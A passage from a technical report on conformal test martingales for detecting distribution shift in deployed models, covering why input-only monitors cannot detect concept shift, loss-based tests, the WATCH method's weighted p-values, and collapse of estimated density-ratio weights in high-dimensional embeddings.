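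A stream that mixes sources can still be exchangeable. If the sources arrive in random order and stable proportions, a conformal test calibrated on the same mixture keeps its guarantee. But if programmers use the service by day and novelists by night, the stream has a daily cycle and is not exchangeable.

### What the remedies assume and hide

Each remedy replaces exchangeability of the whole stream with a different assumption.

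| Remedy | Assumption that replaces exchangeability | Shifts it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle inputs within blocks | Every block resembles a random sample from the same pool | Changes in order or timing within a block |
| Use one input per user or session | The sampled users or sessions are exchangeable | Changes within sessions, or among a few heavy users |
| Compare inputs only with others from the same hour of day | Inputs from the same hour are exchangeable with one another | Changes in how traffic is spread over the day |
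| Use a reference set drawn from representative traffic | New inputs are independent draws from the reference mixture | Growth of a group that the reference set already contains |

Shuffling each day's requests would remove the nuisance alarms in the day-and-night example, but requests would wait up to a day to be tested. It would not help if weekends differed from weekdays. Shuffling within longer blocks covers longer cycles but hides more shifts. Shuffling a whole dataset makes it exchangeable, as Vovk and colleagues note, and no shift in it can then be detected. Han and colleagues shuffled forecast errors within blocks of several lengths before feeding them back to the filter. On one of the transformer streams, even blocks of 192 steps removed every alarm. On the electricity stream, six of nine runs still raised alarms with blocks of 2,048 steps, and only shuffling the entire run reduced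 this to one.

Sampling one input per session prevents a single client's burst from counting many times. Choosing that input at random is better than always taking the first, because always taking the first would hide changes that occur later in conversations. Leong recommends session sampling for traffic with strong dependence but warns that it does not by itself make the stream exchangeable. For the veterans' weekly file, a monitor could sample a different group of about 96,000 patients each week, so that nobody appears twice in a year, but the data would still differ between winter and summer.

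Testing only a sample of the scores delays detection. Han and colleagues kept every 96th forecast-error score, so that no two scores shared a true value. Only 3% of replays then reached the threshold, compared with 63% for the same number of consecutive scores. But a test that needs 16 observations must then wait 1,536 steps. Han and colleagues also added a lasting shift to the true values and monitored every 96th error of the uncorrected models. A detector that restarts its bets raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with the shift, and in none of the matching runs without it.

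Conditioning on time of day requires a separate pool of calibration scores for each hour. In the day-and-night example, daytime and night-time scores would then each get p-values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. If night-time traffic tripled but its scores stayed the same, the monitor would not detect the change. The pools are also small, since 2,400 calibration scores leave only 100 per hour. A weekly rhythm requires 168 pools, and a yearly one requires several years of data. Bursts, and days that are unusual from morning to night, still cause alarms.

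Recalibrating the threshold on a representative reference set cut the false-alarm rate from 23.4% to 2.6% in Leong's mixed-traffic experiment. Such a reference set doesn't correct for dependence, though, and it makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose creative prompts have the highest scores and make up 10% of normal traffic, and their share then doubles to 20%. With a representative reference set, even the best fixed bet typically takes about 350 requests to reach 100. With a reference set that contains no creative writing, it would take only about 100 requests, but even the normal 10% share would eventually trigger an alarm. Leong also suggests a rolling reference set of recent traffic for streams that drift harmlessly over long periods. This assumes that traffic is stable within the window, and it absorbs slow harmful drift just as readily as harmless drift.

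Operators can measure the nuisance-alarm rate before relying on any of these remedies. Han and Qu recommend reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside a control test of the deployed code on exchangeable scores. For an input martingale, this means replaying a normal period twice, once in random order and once in the original order. Frequent alarms in random order indicate a fault in the code or the score. If alarms are frequent only in the original order, the cause is dependence, a cycle or an unnoticed change. The replay can reveal only patterns that the record is long enough to contain, so a monitor tested on last summer's traffic may still raise an alarm in its first winter.

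## Why can inputs alone not reveal a change in how labels depend on them?

An input monitor can fail to raise an alarm even when the model gets every prediction wrong. This happens when the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. A better score, betting function or reference set doesn't help, because the inputs contain no information about the change.

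### The limit and its proof

An alarm rule may use only the inputs x₁, x₂, … and random numbers θ₁, θ₂, … that are independent of them. Any such rule, whether a conformal martingale, a weekly two-sample test or a neural network, has false-alarm level α if its chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α whenever the inputs are exchangeable. This bound holds whatever happens to the labels, because the rule doesn't use them.

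1. Whether the rule ever raises an alarm depends only on the inputs and the random numbers.
2. The probability of an alarm therefore depends only on their joint distribution. Because the random numbers are independent of the inputs, the distribution of the inputs determines this probability completely.
3. The inputs are exchangeable, so the probability is at most α by the definition of the false-alarm level.

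A monitor with a 1% level therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm after such a change, and any alarm it raises is unrelated to the change. The first two steps don't use exchangeability, so even on a seasonal stream, a change only in how labels depend on inputs leaves the distribution of alarm times, including nuisance alarms, the same.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves a related result about individual scores. If the observations are independent and the distribution of the score stays the same, the p-values remain independent and uniform, so no betting strategy can profit from the change. He also uses the chain rule for Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much of a change a score can reveal. For an input and its label, the rule is

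D(x, y) = D(x) + D(y | x)

Here D(x, y) is the average log-evidence for the change from one new observation. D(x) is the part that comes from the input, and D(y | x) is the part that the label adds. The table applies this to the three invented hospital shifts from the start of the report. The last two columns divide ln 100 by the evidence per patient to give roughly how many patients are needed for evidence of 100 to 1.

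| Shift | D(x) | D(y \| x) | Patients, inputs only | Patients, inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.105 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Label | 0.008 | 0.028 | 550 | 125 |
| Concept | 0 | 0.037 | No number is enough | 125 |

### An example with flipped labels

Suppose each input x is a random number between −1 and 1. The label is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the model has learned this rule, so its accuracy is 100%. Then the rule flips, and positive inputs get the label 0 while negative ones get 1. The model keeps making the same predictions, so its accuracy falls to 0%.

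The score is x. With a large calibration set, the p-value is about (1 − x)/2. The table shows the Simple Jumper running on four inputs, starting from a wealth of 1.

| Input x | Prediction | Label, old rule | Label, new rule | p-value | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.000 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.965 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.906 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.898 |

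The last two columns are the same under both rules. The wealth follows the same path with or without the flip, however long the stream runs.

A label martingale would detect the flip almost at once. Suppose its score is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, and its pool holds 1,000 correct predictions. Every error after the flip gets a p-value near 0, and the wealth of a Simple Jumper, which starts at 1, passes 100 at the 15th label.

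### Why the model's outputs don't help

Many monitors use the model's outputs instead of the raw inputs, but a fixed model computes its predicted class, confidence and embeddings from x alone. The proof therefore applies unchanged to rules that use these outputs. If the model in the example reported 99% confidence for an input before the flip, it will report 99% confidence for the same input afterwards. A second fixed model that estimates the first one's errors from x has the same limit.

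Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. A logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 scored those from 2009 to 2018. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores, their entropy and the model's confidence. Solozobov then flipped 3% of the loan-default labels in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 on, and every monitor gave exactly the same readings as before. The monitors' definitions don't involve labels, so flipping every label would have given the same result. Solozobov presents the test as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors.

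Disagreement between fixed models can't reveal a concept shift, because their disagreement on an input is a function of that input alone. Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal some concept shifts. This can work if one of the models has learned from recent labels, but then the monitor is no longer label-free.

Like any other one-number score, a single output can also miss changes in the inputs that barely affect its value. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter that had almost the same confidence, and the martingale behaved as it did on digits. When he used letters without matching their confidence, the martingale grew exponentially.

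An operator who knows what the shift will look like can avoid that blind spot. The best score is then the density ratio introduced earlier, and a martingale with this score would detect the letters. But if the only change is in how labels depend on inputs, the ratio is 1 for every input, so the best label-free score is a constant and carries no information about the change.

Conversely, scores that use labels can miss a change in the inputs. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs (x, y) with a correlation of 0.5 and scored each label by its probability density given the input. After 10,000 pairs, he moved the mean of x from 0 to 20 and the mean of y from 0 to 10, which left P(y | x) unchanged. The old and new pairs formed two completely separate clusters, yet the p-values stayed uniform. Moving both means to only 2 did change P(y | x) and drove the wealth above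 10²⁵⁵. Missing the larger shift did not harm the predictions, since their error rate and interval width stayed the same.

### When outcomes reach the inputs

The limit holds only while a change in the labels does not affect the inputs. In the hospital model, x records whether a patient had a hospital stay in the past year. If better care after discharge keeps more patients out of hospital, fewer will have a recent stay in later months, and P(x) will shift. An input monitor can then detect the change, because the new inputs include past outcomes.

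A model's errors can also affect who uses it. If a music service's recommendations stop matching its listeners' tastes, its most enthusiastic users may leave, which changes the mix of later requests. Such changes appear late and could have many other causes.

Some monitoring data, such as complaints, chargebacks and human reviewers' decisions, depends partly on the true outcome, so it can reveal a concept shift. These signals act as early or noisy labels. The share of loans that a fixed model rejects is not such a signal, because it depends only on the inputs.

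### Can unlabelled monitoring detect concept drift?

Many papers describe their methods as detecting concept drift without labels. *STUDD* (2021), for example, trains a "student" model to imitate the deployed model and watches for inputs on which the imitation fails. Whether such a claim is true depends on the kind of drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds.

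| Kind of drift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | Can an input monitor detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Changes | Stays the same | Yes |
| Real | Stays the same | Changes | No |
| Mixed | Changes | Changes | Yes, through the change in P(x) |

In this report's terms, virtual drift is covariate shift, and real and mixed drift are both concept shift. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in usage. Gomes and colleagues call any change in P(y | x) real drift, even if P(x) changes too. Input monitors can therefore detect some real drift by their definition, but none by Tan and colleagues'.

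Unlabelled data can reveal a change in P(y | x) if P(x) changes too, according to the summary of Žliobaitė's *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010) in Krempl and Spiliopoulou's *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (2013). A detector that uses only the inputs raises a false alarm about the labels when only P(x) changes, and misses the change when only P(y | x) does. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) cites the same 2010 paper for the impossibility of detecting a change in P(y | x) alone. A conformal test's guarantee doesn't limit false alarms about the labels, since the inputs really have changed.

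Evidence that links a change in the inputs to a change in how labels depend on them has to come from outside the unlabelled stream. Suppose labelled records from past winters show that whenever flu arrives, clinic visits rise and so does the risk for patients of a given kind. A new rise in visits is then reasonable evidence that the risks have changed too. Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe methods that learn such links from old labelled data and use them to update the model before new labels arrive. These methods fail if the next shift doesn't follow the historical pattern.

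Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, are more optimistic about input monitoring. They accept that a pure change in P(y | x) is invisible. But they argue that, without a specific reason to expect P(x) to stay fixed, it is a weaker assumption that the change will show up in the inputs. This is plausible, since real events seldom change the labels and leave hundreds of input fields exactly as they were. But the accompanying change in the inputs may be tiny. With independent observations, Pinsker's inequality limits the chance that any rule with level α has raised an alarm within n observations of the change to

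α + √(n D(x) / 2)

If D(x) is 0.0001, the chance of an alarm within 200 observations is at most α plus 10 percentage points, even if every prediction is now wrong.

In mixed drift, the alarm also does not show how much P(y | x) has changed. Solozobov added noise to three of the loan inputs, once with the original labels and once with up to 20% of them flipped. All four monitors gave identical readings in the two cases. These readings would have been hard to interpret anyway, because from 2012 on all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds even without any artificial change.

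Vovk defines concept shift as a change in P(x | y), which often changes the input distribution P(x) too, because P(x) is an average of P(x | y) over the labels. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have flu and the rest have colds, and fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of colds. Then 31% of all patients have a fever. If a new strain of flu causes fever in only 50% of cases, that share drops to 22%, which an input monitor can detect. But the changes for different labels can also cancel out, as in the flipped-label example, where P(x | y) changes completely for both labels and P(x) stays the same. Vovk's test for concept shift needs labels because it compares each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label.

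### One input shift, several causes

Even when the inputs do change, an alarm doesn't identify the cause. In an invented example, a clinic looks for a pattern of symptoms typical of dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. At first, 10% of patients have dengue. The pattern appears in 70% of them and in 20% of the others, so 25% of all patients show the pattern. That share then rises to 34%. The table gives three possible explanations.

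| | Patients with dengue | Risk with the pattern | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 28% | 4% |
| Dengue outbreak | 28% | 58% | 13% |
| Another virus causes the same symptoms | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| More patients with the pattern come to the clinic, at unchanged risks | 12% | 28% | 4% |

Doctors should take the pattern much more seriously than before if there is an outbreak, but somewhat less seriously if another virus is responsible. Yet every input monitor behaves identically in all three cases, since 34% of patients have the pattern in each. Telling the cases apart requires either an extra assumption or labels, which could be used in a second martingale that runs alongside the first.

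One such assumption is label shift, which keeps the 70% and the 20% fixed. If π is the share of patients with dengue before the change and π′ the share afterwards, then

0.34 = 0.7π′ + 0.2(1 − π′)

which gives π′ = 0.28. The unlabelled inputs now determine the new disease rate, and with it every new risk in the outbreak row.

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, turn this assumption into a detector. Bayes' rule lets them write the ratio of the new density of an input to the old one as

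P′(x) / P(x) = (π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)) P(y = 1 | x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

An ordinary classifier estimates P(y = 1 | x), so the detector needs no new model. In the example, the ratio is 2 × P(y = 1 | x) + 0.8. For a patient with the pattern, this gives 2 × 0.28 + 0.8 = 1.36, which matches 0.34/0.25. Evans and G'Sell multiply these ratios in a CUSUM rule, and average over possible values of π′ when they don't know it. In simulations, their method outperformed other detectors when label shift was the only change. Its performance depends on how well the classifier estimates the probabilities.

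The data can only partly test the assumption. If the pattern appeared in 75% of patients, label shift could not fully explain it, because the share would be only 70% even if every patient had dengue. Any share between 20% and 70% fits some value of π′. If the rule that links inputs to labels flips, as in the earlier example, P(x) stays the same, so the method correctly estimates that the label frequencies haven't changed but doesn't detect the collapse in accuracy.

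### A simulation with mental-health data

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the source of the earlier results on late labels, shows how standard monitors respond to real drift. It simulates a survey of mental health among technology workers, and a classifier uses 22 answers to predict whether a person has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, the simulation weakened the link between treatment and one of these answers, how much the person's mental health interferes with work, by up to 50%, as if more people were turning to self-help. Treatment has no effect on any of the 22 inputs in the simulator, so P(x) stays the same by construction. The classifier's precision still fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and its accuracy from 79% to 70%.

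Three kinds of input monitor followed the drift. None was a conformal test, but the limit applies to them all the same.

- The first was the monitor with the sporadic alerts mentioned earlier. It compared distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the largest of the 22 values exceeded the alarm threshold at 14 of the 21 steps, counting the starting point. It did so at step 2, when precision was still 0.78, but not at step 15, when precision was 0.66.
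- Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found at least one input with a p-value below 0.05 at 9 of the 21 steps. With 22 tests per step, chance alone could explain that many.
- A reconstruction error stayed between 0.200 and 0.211 and never triggered an alarm.

The p-value for age was below 0.23 at every step, including the one before the drift began. The simulated ages therefore probably differed a little from the reference data throughout. A test that accumulates evidence could eventually raise an alarm about this difference, and an operator might mistake that alarm for a sign of the drift.

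The precision detector described earlier caught the drift easily, but only once labels had arrived. Each step represents about 1.7 days, so the simulation covers roughly a month. The last column is the time of the first alarm with instant labels, plus the label lag.

| Label lag | First alarm in the simulation | First alarm if the simulation had continued |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | Day 10 |
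| One week | Step 10 | Day 17 |
| One month | None | Day 40 |
| One year | None | Day 375 |

The missing alarms in the last two rows are therefore due to the short simulation. The labels would still have revealed the drift, but with a one-year lag the model would first have run for a year with degraded precision. In a synthetic stream of 100,000 examples with three abrupt concept drifts, Gomes and colleagues found that late labels lengthened the periods in which accuracy was below 50%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced two-class problem.

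The simulator can also be used for stress tests before deployment. One such test weakened the links between treatment and the five most influential inputs, one at a time. Weakening the link with work interference by 28% pushed precision below 0.7. For the other four links, precision never stayed below 0.7, even at 50%. Such a test can't detect a shift in the live stream, but it can show an operator which relationships most need checking against fresh labels.

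## Does an alarm on the inputs mean that the model has got worse?

An alarm on the inputs is evidence that the inputs have changed, but the model's accuracy may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. Researchers disagree about whether to raise an alarm before anyone knows which has happened.

### The case for an early warning

A model's measured accuracy is an average over its validation set, so it no longer applies once the live inputs differ from that set. The labels needed to measure accuracy again may take months to arrive. Liu and colleagues argue that monitoring the inputs gives an early warning, which can prompt human review, further data collection or retraining.

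Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue for a different kind of monitor in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, but their simulation shows how much such a warning can matter. Half of the points lie near the origin and have label 0, and the other half lie near a circle of radius 1 and have label 1. In the training data, the circle points all come from a 120-degree arc on the right, so a logistic regression can separate the classes with a straight line. After deployment, they come from the whole circle.

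The labels still depend on position in the same way, so this is a pure covariate shift. But most of the circle points are now on the wrong side of the line, and by a rough calculation the error rate rises to about 30%. A third of the new inputs are far from any training input. A gambler who stakes everything on small p-values from a nearest-neighbour score would typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 45 inputs, without seeing any labels.

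### The case for waiting until the loss rises

Podkopaev and Ramdas also give an example of a harmless shift. Two classes form round clusters centred at −2 and 2 on the first coordinate, and the share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%. The average first coordinate moves from 0.8 to −0.8, but because the clusters barely overlap, the error rate of the best classifier for the old data rises only from about 2% to 3%.

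If only P(x) changes, the error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. In the circle example the distance is one third, and the error rate rises by nearly that much. With a distance of 0.01, the error rate can't rise by more than one percentage point. A sensitive monitor on a busy stream may eventually raise an alarm in either case.

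Responding to harmless shifts uses up labels. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated a stream in which the inputs changed but the labelling rule did not. Retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. On two streams where the rule did change, the same policy raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 on one and from 0.604 to 0.862 on the other.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the loss itself. Their null hypothesis is

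R_new ≤ R_old + ε

where R is the model's expected loss, such as its error rate, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The test needs labels from before and after deployment, and the loss must be bounded.

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the old loss from a labelled holdout set.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the new loss. This bound must stay valid however often the operator checks it.
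3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε.

The two bounds share the allowed false-alarm probability. In one simulation, a holdout set of 1,000 points added a margin of about 2.5 percentage points to an error rate of about 13%. With ε at 5 percentage points, the lower bound on the new error rate must then exceed about 20% to raise an alarm.

If the new data keep drifting, the test tracks the average loss since deployment, which is slow to reflect harm that comes late. If the error rate doubles from 13% to 26% after 10,000 observations, for example, the average takes more than 6,000 further observations to rise by 5 percentage points. Starting a separate test at every observation avoids this problem, but then the only guarantee about false alarms is a minimum mean time until one occurs.

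Tests on images confirmed that the visibility of a change can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the frame. Only the movement consistently raised a network's error rate by more than 10 percentage points, although people would probably find it the easiest change to ignore. Of three levels of fog in small photographs, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

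### Conformal martingales under label shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested whether a label martingale could serve the same purpose. They moved the two clusters closer together, to −1 and 1, and used the best classifier for data with 25% of points in the second class. The score was the total probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, which is zero for a correct prediction. They ran 50 martingales in each of five situations. The error rates in the table follow from the simulation's formulas.

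| Share of the second class | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% from the start | 26% throughout | No detection |
| 25% for 100 points, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | A small fraction raised an alarm |
| Rises slowly from 10% to 45% | 9% to 18% | Weak detection |
| Rises slowly from 50% to 85% | 19% to 29% | Weak detection, much like the row above |
| Rises in large steps from 10% to 90% | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

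The first result is mostly due to the set-up, which gave the martingales no data from before the shift. A calibration set like those Vovk and colleagues use would have supplied some. The two slow drifts show a more basic limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare both with the original error rate of 13%, so they class the first as benign and the second as harmful. A martingale with a growing pool instead compares each observation with earlier ones in the same stream, and in both streams the error rate rises by about 9 points from its starting value. A calibration set would make the drifts easier to tell apart, but the alarm would still not correspond to any particular rise in the loss.

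### How WATCH responds to an input alarm

Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, responds to an input alarm by making an adjustment instead of retraining. It monitors models that output prediction intervals, or sets of candidate labels, meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. Coverage is the share that do contain it.

| Step | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Run an input martingale with a nearest-neighbour score | None |
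| 2. Alongside it, run an ordinary label martingale on the model's errors | Old and new |
| 3. When the input martingale reaches a threshold, freeze the calibration set and start estimating how the inputs have changed | None |
| 4. Reweight the calibration scores to match the new inputs, and recompute the prediction intervals | Old only |
| 5. Continue the label martingale with weighted p-values, and raise an alarm if the new errors still don't fit | Old and new |

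The weight of an input is the density ratio w(x), its new density divided by its old one. In the covariate-shift table for the toy hospital, patients with a recent stay rose from 20% to 40% of the total, so each gets a weight of 2. The others fell from 80% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 0.75. The weighted event rate in the old data is then 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is the true rate after the shift. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives the general identity that, if P(y | x) stays the same, the weighted average of any quantity over the old distribution equals its plain average over the new one.

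In practice, the operator has to estimate the density ratio. The usual method, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes it, is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, that input's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the numbers are unequal, the operator also multiplies by the number of old inputs divided by the number of new ones. Clipping the most extreme weights keeps a few observations from dominating.

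The weighted p-value replaces counts of scores with sums of weights. If G is now the total weight of the scores above the newest, E the total weight of those equal to it (including its own) and W the total of all the weights, then

p = (G + θE) / W

Suppose a calibration set holds six young patients with errors of 1 to 6 and three old patients with errors of 7, 8 and 9. A new old patient has an error of 7.5. With equal weights, p = (2 + θ)/10, which lies between 0.2 and 0.3. If the share of old patients has doubled from a third to two thirds, each old patient gets a weight of 2 and each young patient 0.5. Then p = (4 + 2θ)/11, which lies between 0.36 and 0.55. The p-value rises because the weights account for the larger share of old patients, for whom an error of 7.5 is ordinary.

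### What the weighted test assumes

The null hypothesis is that all pairs are independent and follow

- P(x) P(y | x) before the adjustment starts
- ŵ(x) P(x) P(y | x) afterwards

where ŵ is the estimated density ratio. An alarm is therefore evidence that P(y | x) has changed, that the estimated ratio is wrong, or both. The estimate is never exactly right, and it is poorest just after the shift, when few new inputs have arrived.

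Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. They withdrew this claim after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and otherwise it is another fair toss. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but a gambler who bets on a small third p-value whenever the second is below 0.5 makes an average profit of 8.3% on that bet.

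The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that, given the set of past values, a new observation does not depend on their order. WATCH's null hypothesis already assumes independent observations, which satisfies this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

Freezing the calibration set also means that the p-values are no longer independent, as with any fixed reference set, so strictly the theorem covers only the first p-value after the adjustment. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing a new calibration set for every observation or assuming that the set is large enough for its scores to match the true distribution exactly. WATCH has no penalty for sampling error like the one in Shaer and colleagues' method, so its false-alarm guarantee depends on that assumption.

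### Experiments with harmless and harmful shifts

Prinster and colleagues used a version of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey, with 33,005 records. They trained a neural network on a third of the records and used another third for calibration. The stream held 3,000 people. After the first 500, the sampling favoured younger and better-educated people, whose health tends to vary less. The results are averages over 200 runs.

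Coverage of the ordinary intervals rose after the change and stayed at or above 90%. The standard label martingale still raised an alarm under both the Ville and Shiryaev–Roberts rules. It bets on large p-values as well as small ones, so unusually small errors can trigger an alarm, as can unusually large ones. A martingale can therefore respond to harmless shifts even when it uses labels. The weighted martingale raised no alarm on average, and WATCH's intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage.

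In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers changed the brightness of some images and left others clean. With the mildest change and more than half of the images clean, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With a level 3 change and 40% clean, the weighted martingale rose but stayed below the threshold, and with a level 5 change and 30% clean, it raised an alarm.

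Averaged over all types of corruption, the weighted version cut unnecessary alarms on mildly corrupted photographs from 34.3 to 12.2. At the highest level of corruption, it cut the mean detection delay from 170 observations to 130. These results partly reflect design choices. Prinster and colleagues classed the mild mixtures as harmless in advance, and in the brightness test WATCH's validation data included some corrupted images, which helped it estimate the weights.

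They also compared WATCH with tracking the loss directly, where the loss is the share of intervals that miss the true label. The harmful shifts were concept shifts, which they created by altering the labels in three datasets. The table gives the mean delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while the last two only control the mean time to a false alarm.

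| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Loss test | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Loss change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, the difference was small on two of the datasets, though the loss detector needed over 100 times as much computing time. The loss methods also react only when more intervals miss their labels, so they would not have raised an alarm on the beneficial shift in the health survey. All four methods received every label immediately.

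### Diagnosing a shift from two martingales

WATCH combines its two martingales to diagnose the cause of a shift. Each pattern has at least one other possible explanation.

| Input martingale | Weighted label martingale | WATCH's diagnosis | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Harmless covariate shift | A harmful shift, with too few labels so far to show it |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Concept shift combined with a moderate covariate shift, or badly estimated weights |
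| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | A covariate shift that the input score misses or is slow to detect |

In the health survey, the average results matched the right diagnosis for one shift of each kind. Those shifts occurred separately, though, and two alarms can't rule out a mixture. Suppose the share of toy-hospital patients with a recent stay rises from 20% to 40%, while better care halves their risk from 60% to 30%. The weights are again 2 and 0.75, so the reweighted data give a predicted event rate of 30%, but the actual rate is 18%. Both martingales can raise an alarm, and WATCH would then diagnose an extreme covariate shift, even though the weights are correct and the mismatch comes entirely from the change in risk.

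The absence of an alarm from the input martingale is also only weak evidence that the model has not got worse. In the earlier example of a clinic that comes to see only 70-year-olds, each patient's age is as far from the old average as before, so the input martingale stays flat. If the model makes larger errors for 70-year-olds than for 50-year-olds, the label martingale can still raise an alarm. WATCH would then wrongly report a concept shift.

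The diagnosis can also depend on which data arrive first. For the toy label shift, which also changes P(y | x), it took about 550 patients to reach evidence of 100 to 1 from inputs alone, and 125 with labels. With immediate labels, the label alarm would probably come first, and WATCH would correctly diagnose a concept shift. If the labels came three months late, the input alarm could easily come first, and the same shift would look like an extreme covariate shift.

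A check on the weights can separate some of these cases without new labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes testing, as inputs arrive, whether a given set of weights makes the old inputs resemble the new ones. If the weights do this and the labels still don't fit, concept shift is the more likely explanation. If they don't, the weights may be at fault. In one of WATCH's simulations, a logistic regression couldn't separate the old inputs from the new, and its poor weights led to an alarm. A neural network estimated the weights well enough to avoid the alarm.

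Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes a one-off test of the covariate-shift assumptions that uses a labelled sample from the new distribution. Like WATCH's alarm, a rejection shows that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong but not which, and a pass confirms neither.

Weighting can't help where the old data contain nothing comparable. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that every new input must have been possible under the old distribution. Otherwise there is no old relationship between inputs and labels to compare with the new one. WATCH raises an alarm sooner in such cases. When a new input's own weight makes up at least 10% of the total, the 90% interval has to include every possible label, and WATCH then deliberately lowers the p-value by setting θ to 0. Oda's monitor instead reports that the old and new data are "incomparable", which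 describes the situation better than calling the shift harmless or harmful.

Oda also reimplemented WATCH and tested it on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, with any shift occurring halfway through. WATCH correctly diagnosed every shift it detected. It detected abrupt changes in the labelling rule within 34 to 51 observations and covariate shifts within 55 to 103. But it missed three of five subtler changes, in which only a threshold in the labelling rule moved, and took 821 and 5,506 observations to detect the other two. On two of five streams without a shift, it raised false alarms at every CUSUM threshold tried, up to 10,000. These rates are rough, because Oda used few streams and was comparing WATCH with a rival method. The false alarms are still a concern, because Oda attributes them to unstable weights.

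### When the weights collapse

Density ratios are hardest to estimate for the inputs that many modern models use. Leong tried reweighting after a shift in the prompts sent to four safety classifiers. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression that compared embeddings of 300 calibration prompts with embeddings of new prompts, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights cancel out in the p-value and in the prediction sets, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

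Each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups perfectly. It then treats every old prompt as certainly old, so its output doesn't identify which old prompts most resemble the new ones.

The effective sample size, a common summary of the weights, does not reveal this failure. It is calculated as (Σw)²/Σw² and estimates how many equally weighted observations would be as informative as the weighted ones. For 1,000 toy-hospital patients with weights of 2 and 0.75, it is 800. For Leong's collapsed weights, it was about 300 out of 300, the best possible value, because the weights were all equal.

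Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, stopped the weights from collapsing for two large classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. When the new prompts were known attempts to get around safety rules, coverage rose close to the 90% target for both models, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

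This is good evidence about the collapse but weaker evidence that the repaired weights were right. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two labels, a set that contains both always covers the true one, so coverage can rise while the predictions become useless.

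In WATCH, the same collapse could instead cause an alarm. If 300 calibration observations each had a weight of 0.1 and a new one had a weight of 10, the new one would make up a quarter of the total weight. WATCH would then lower its p-value as described above, and the resulting alarm would look like a sign of extreme covariate shift even if the inputs had changed only slightly.

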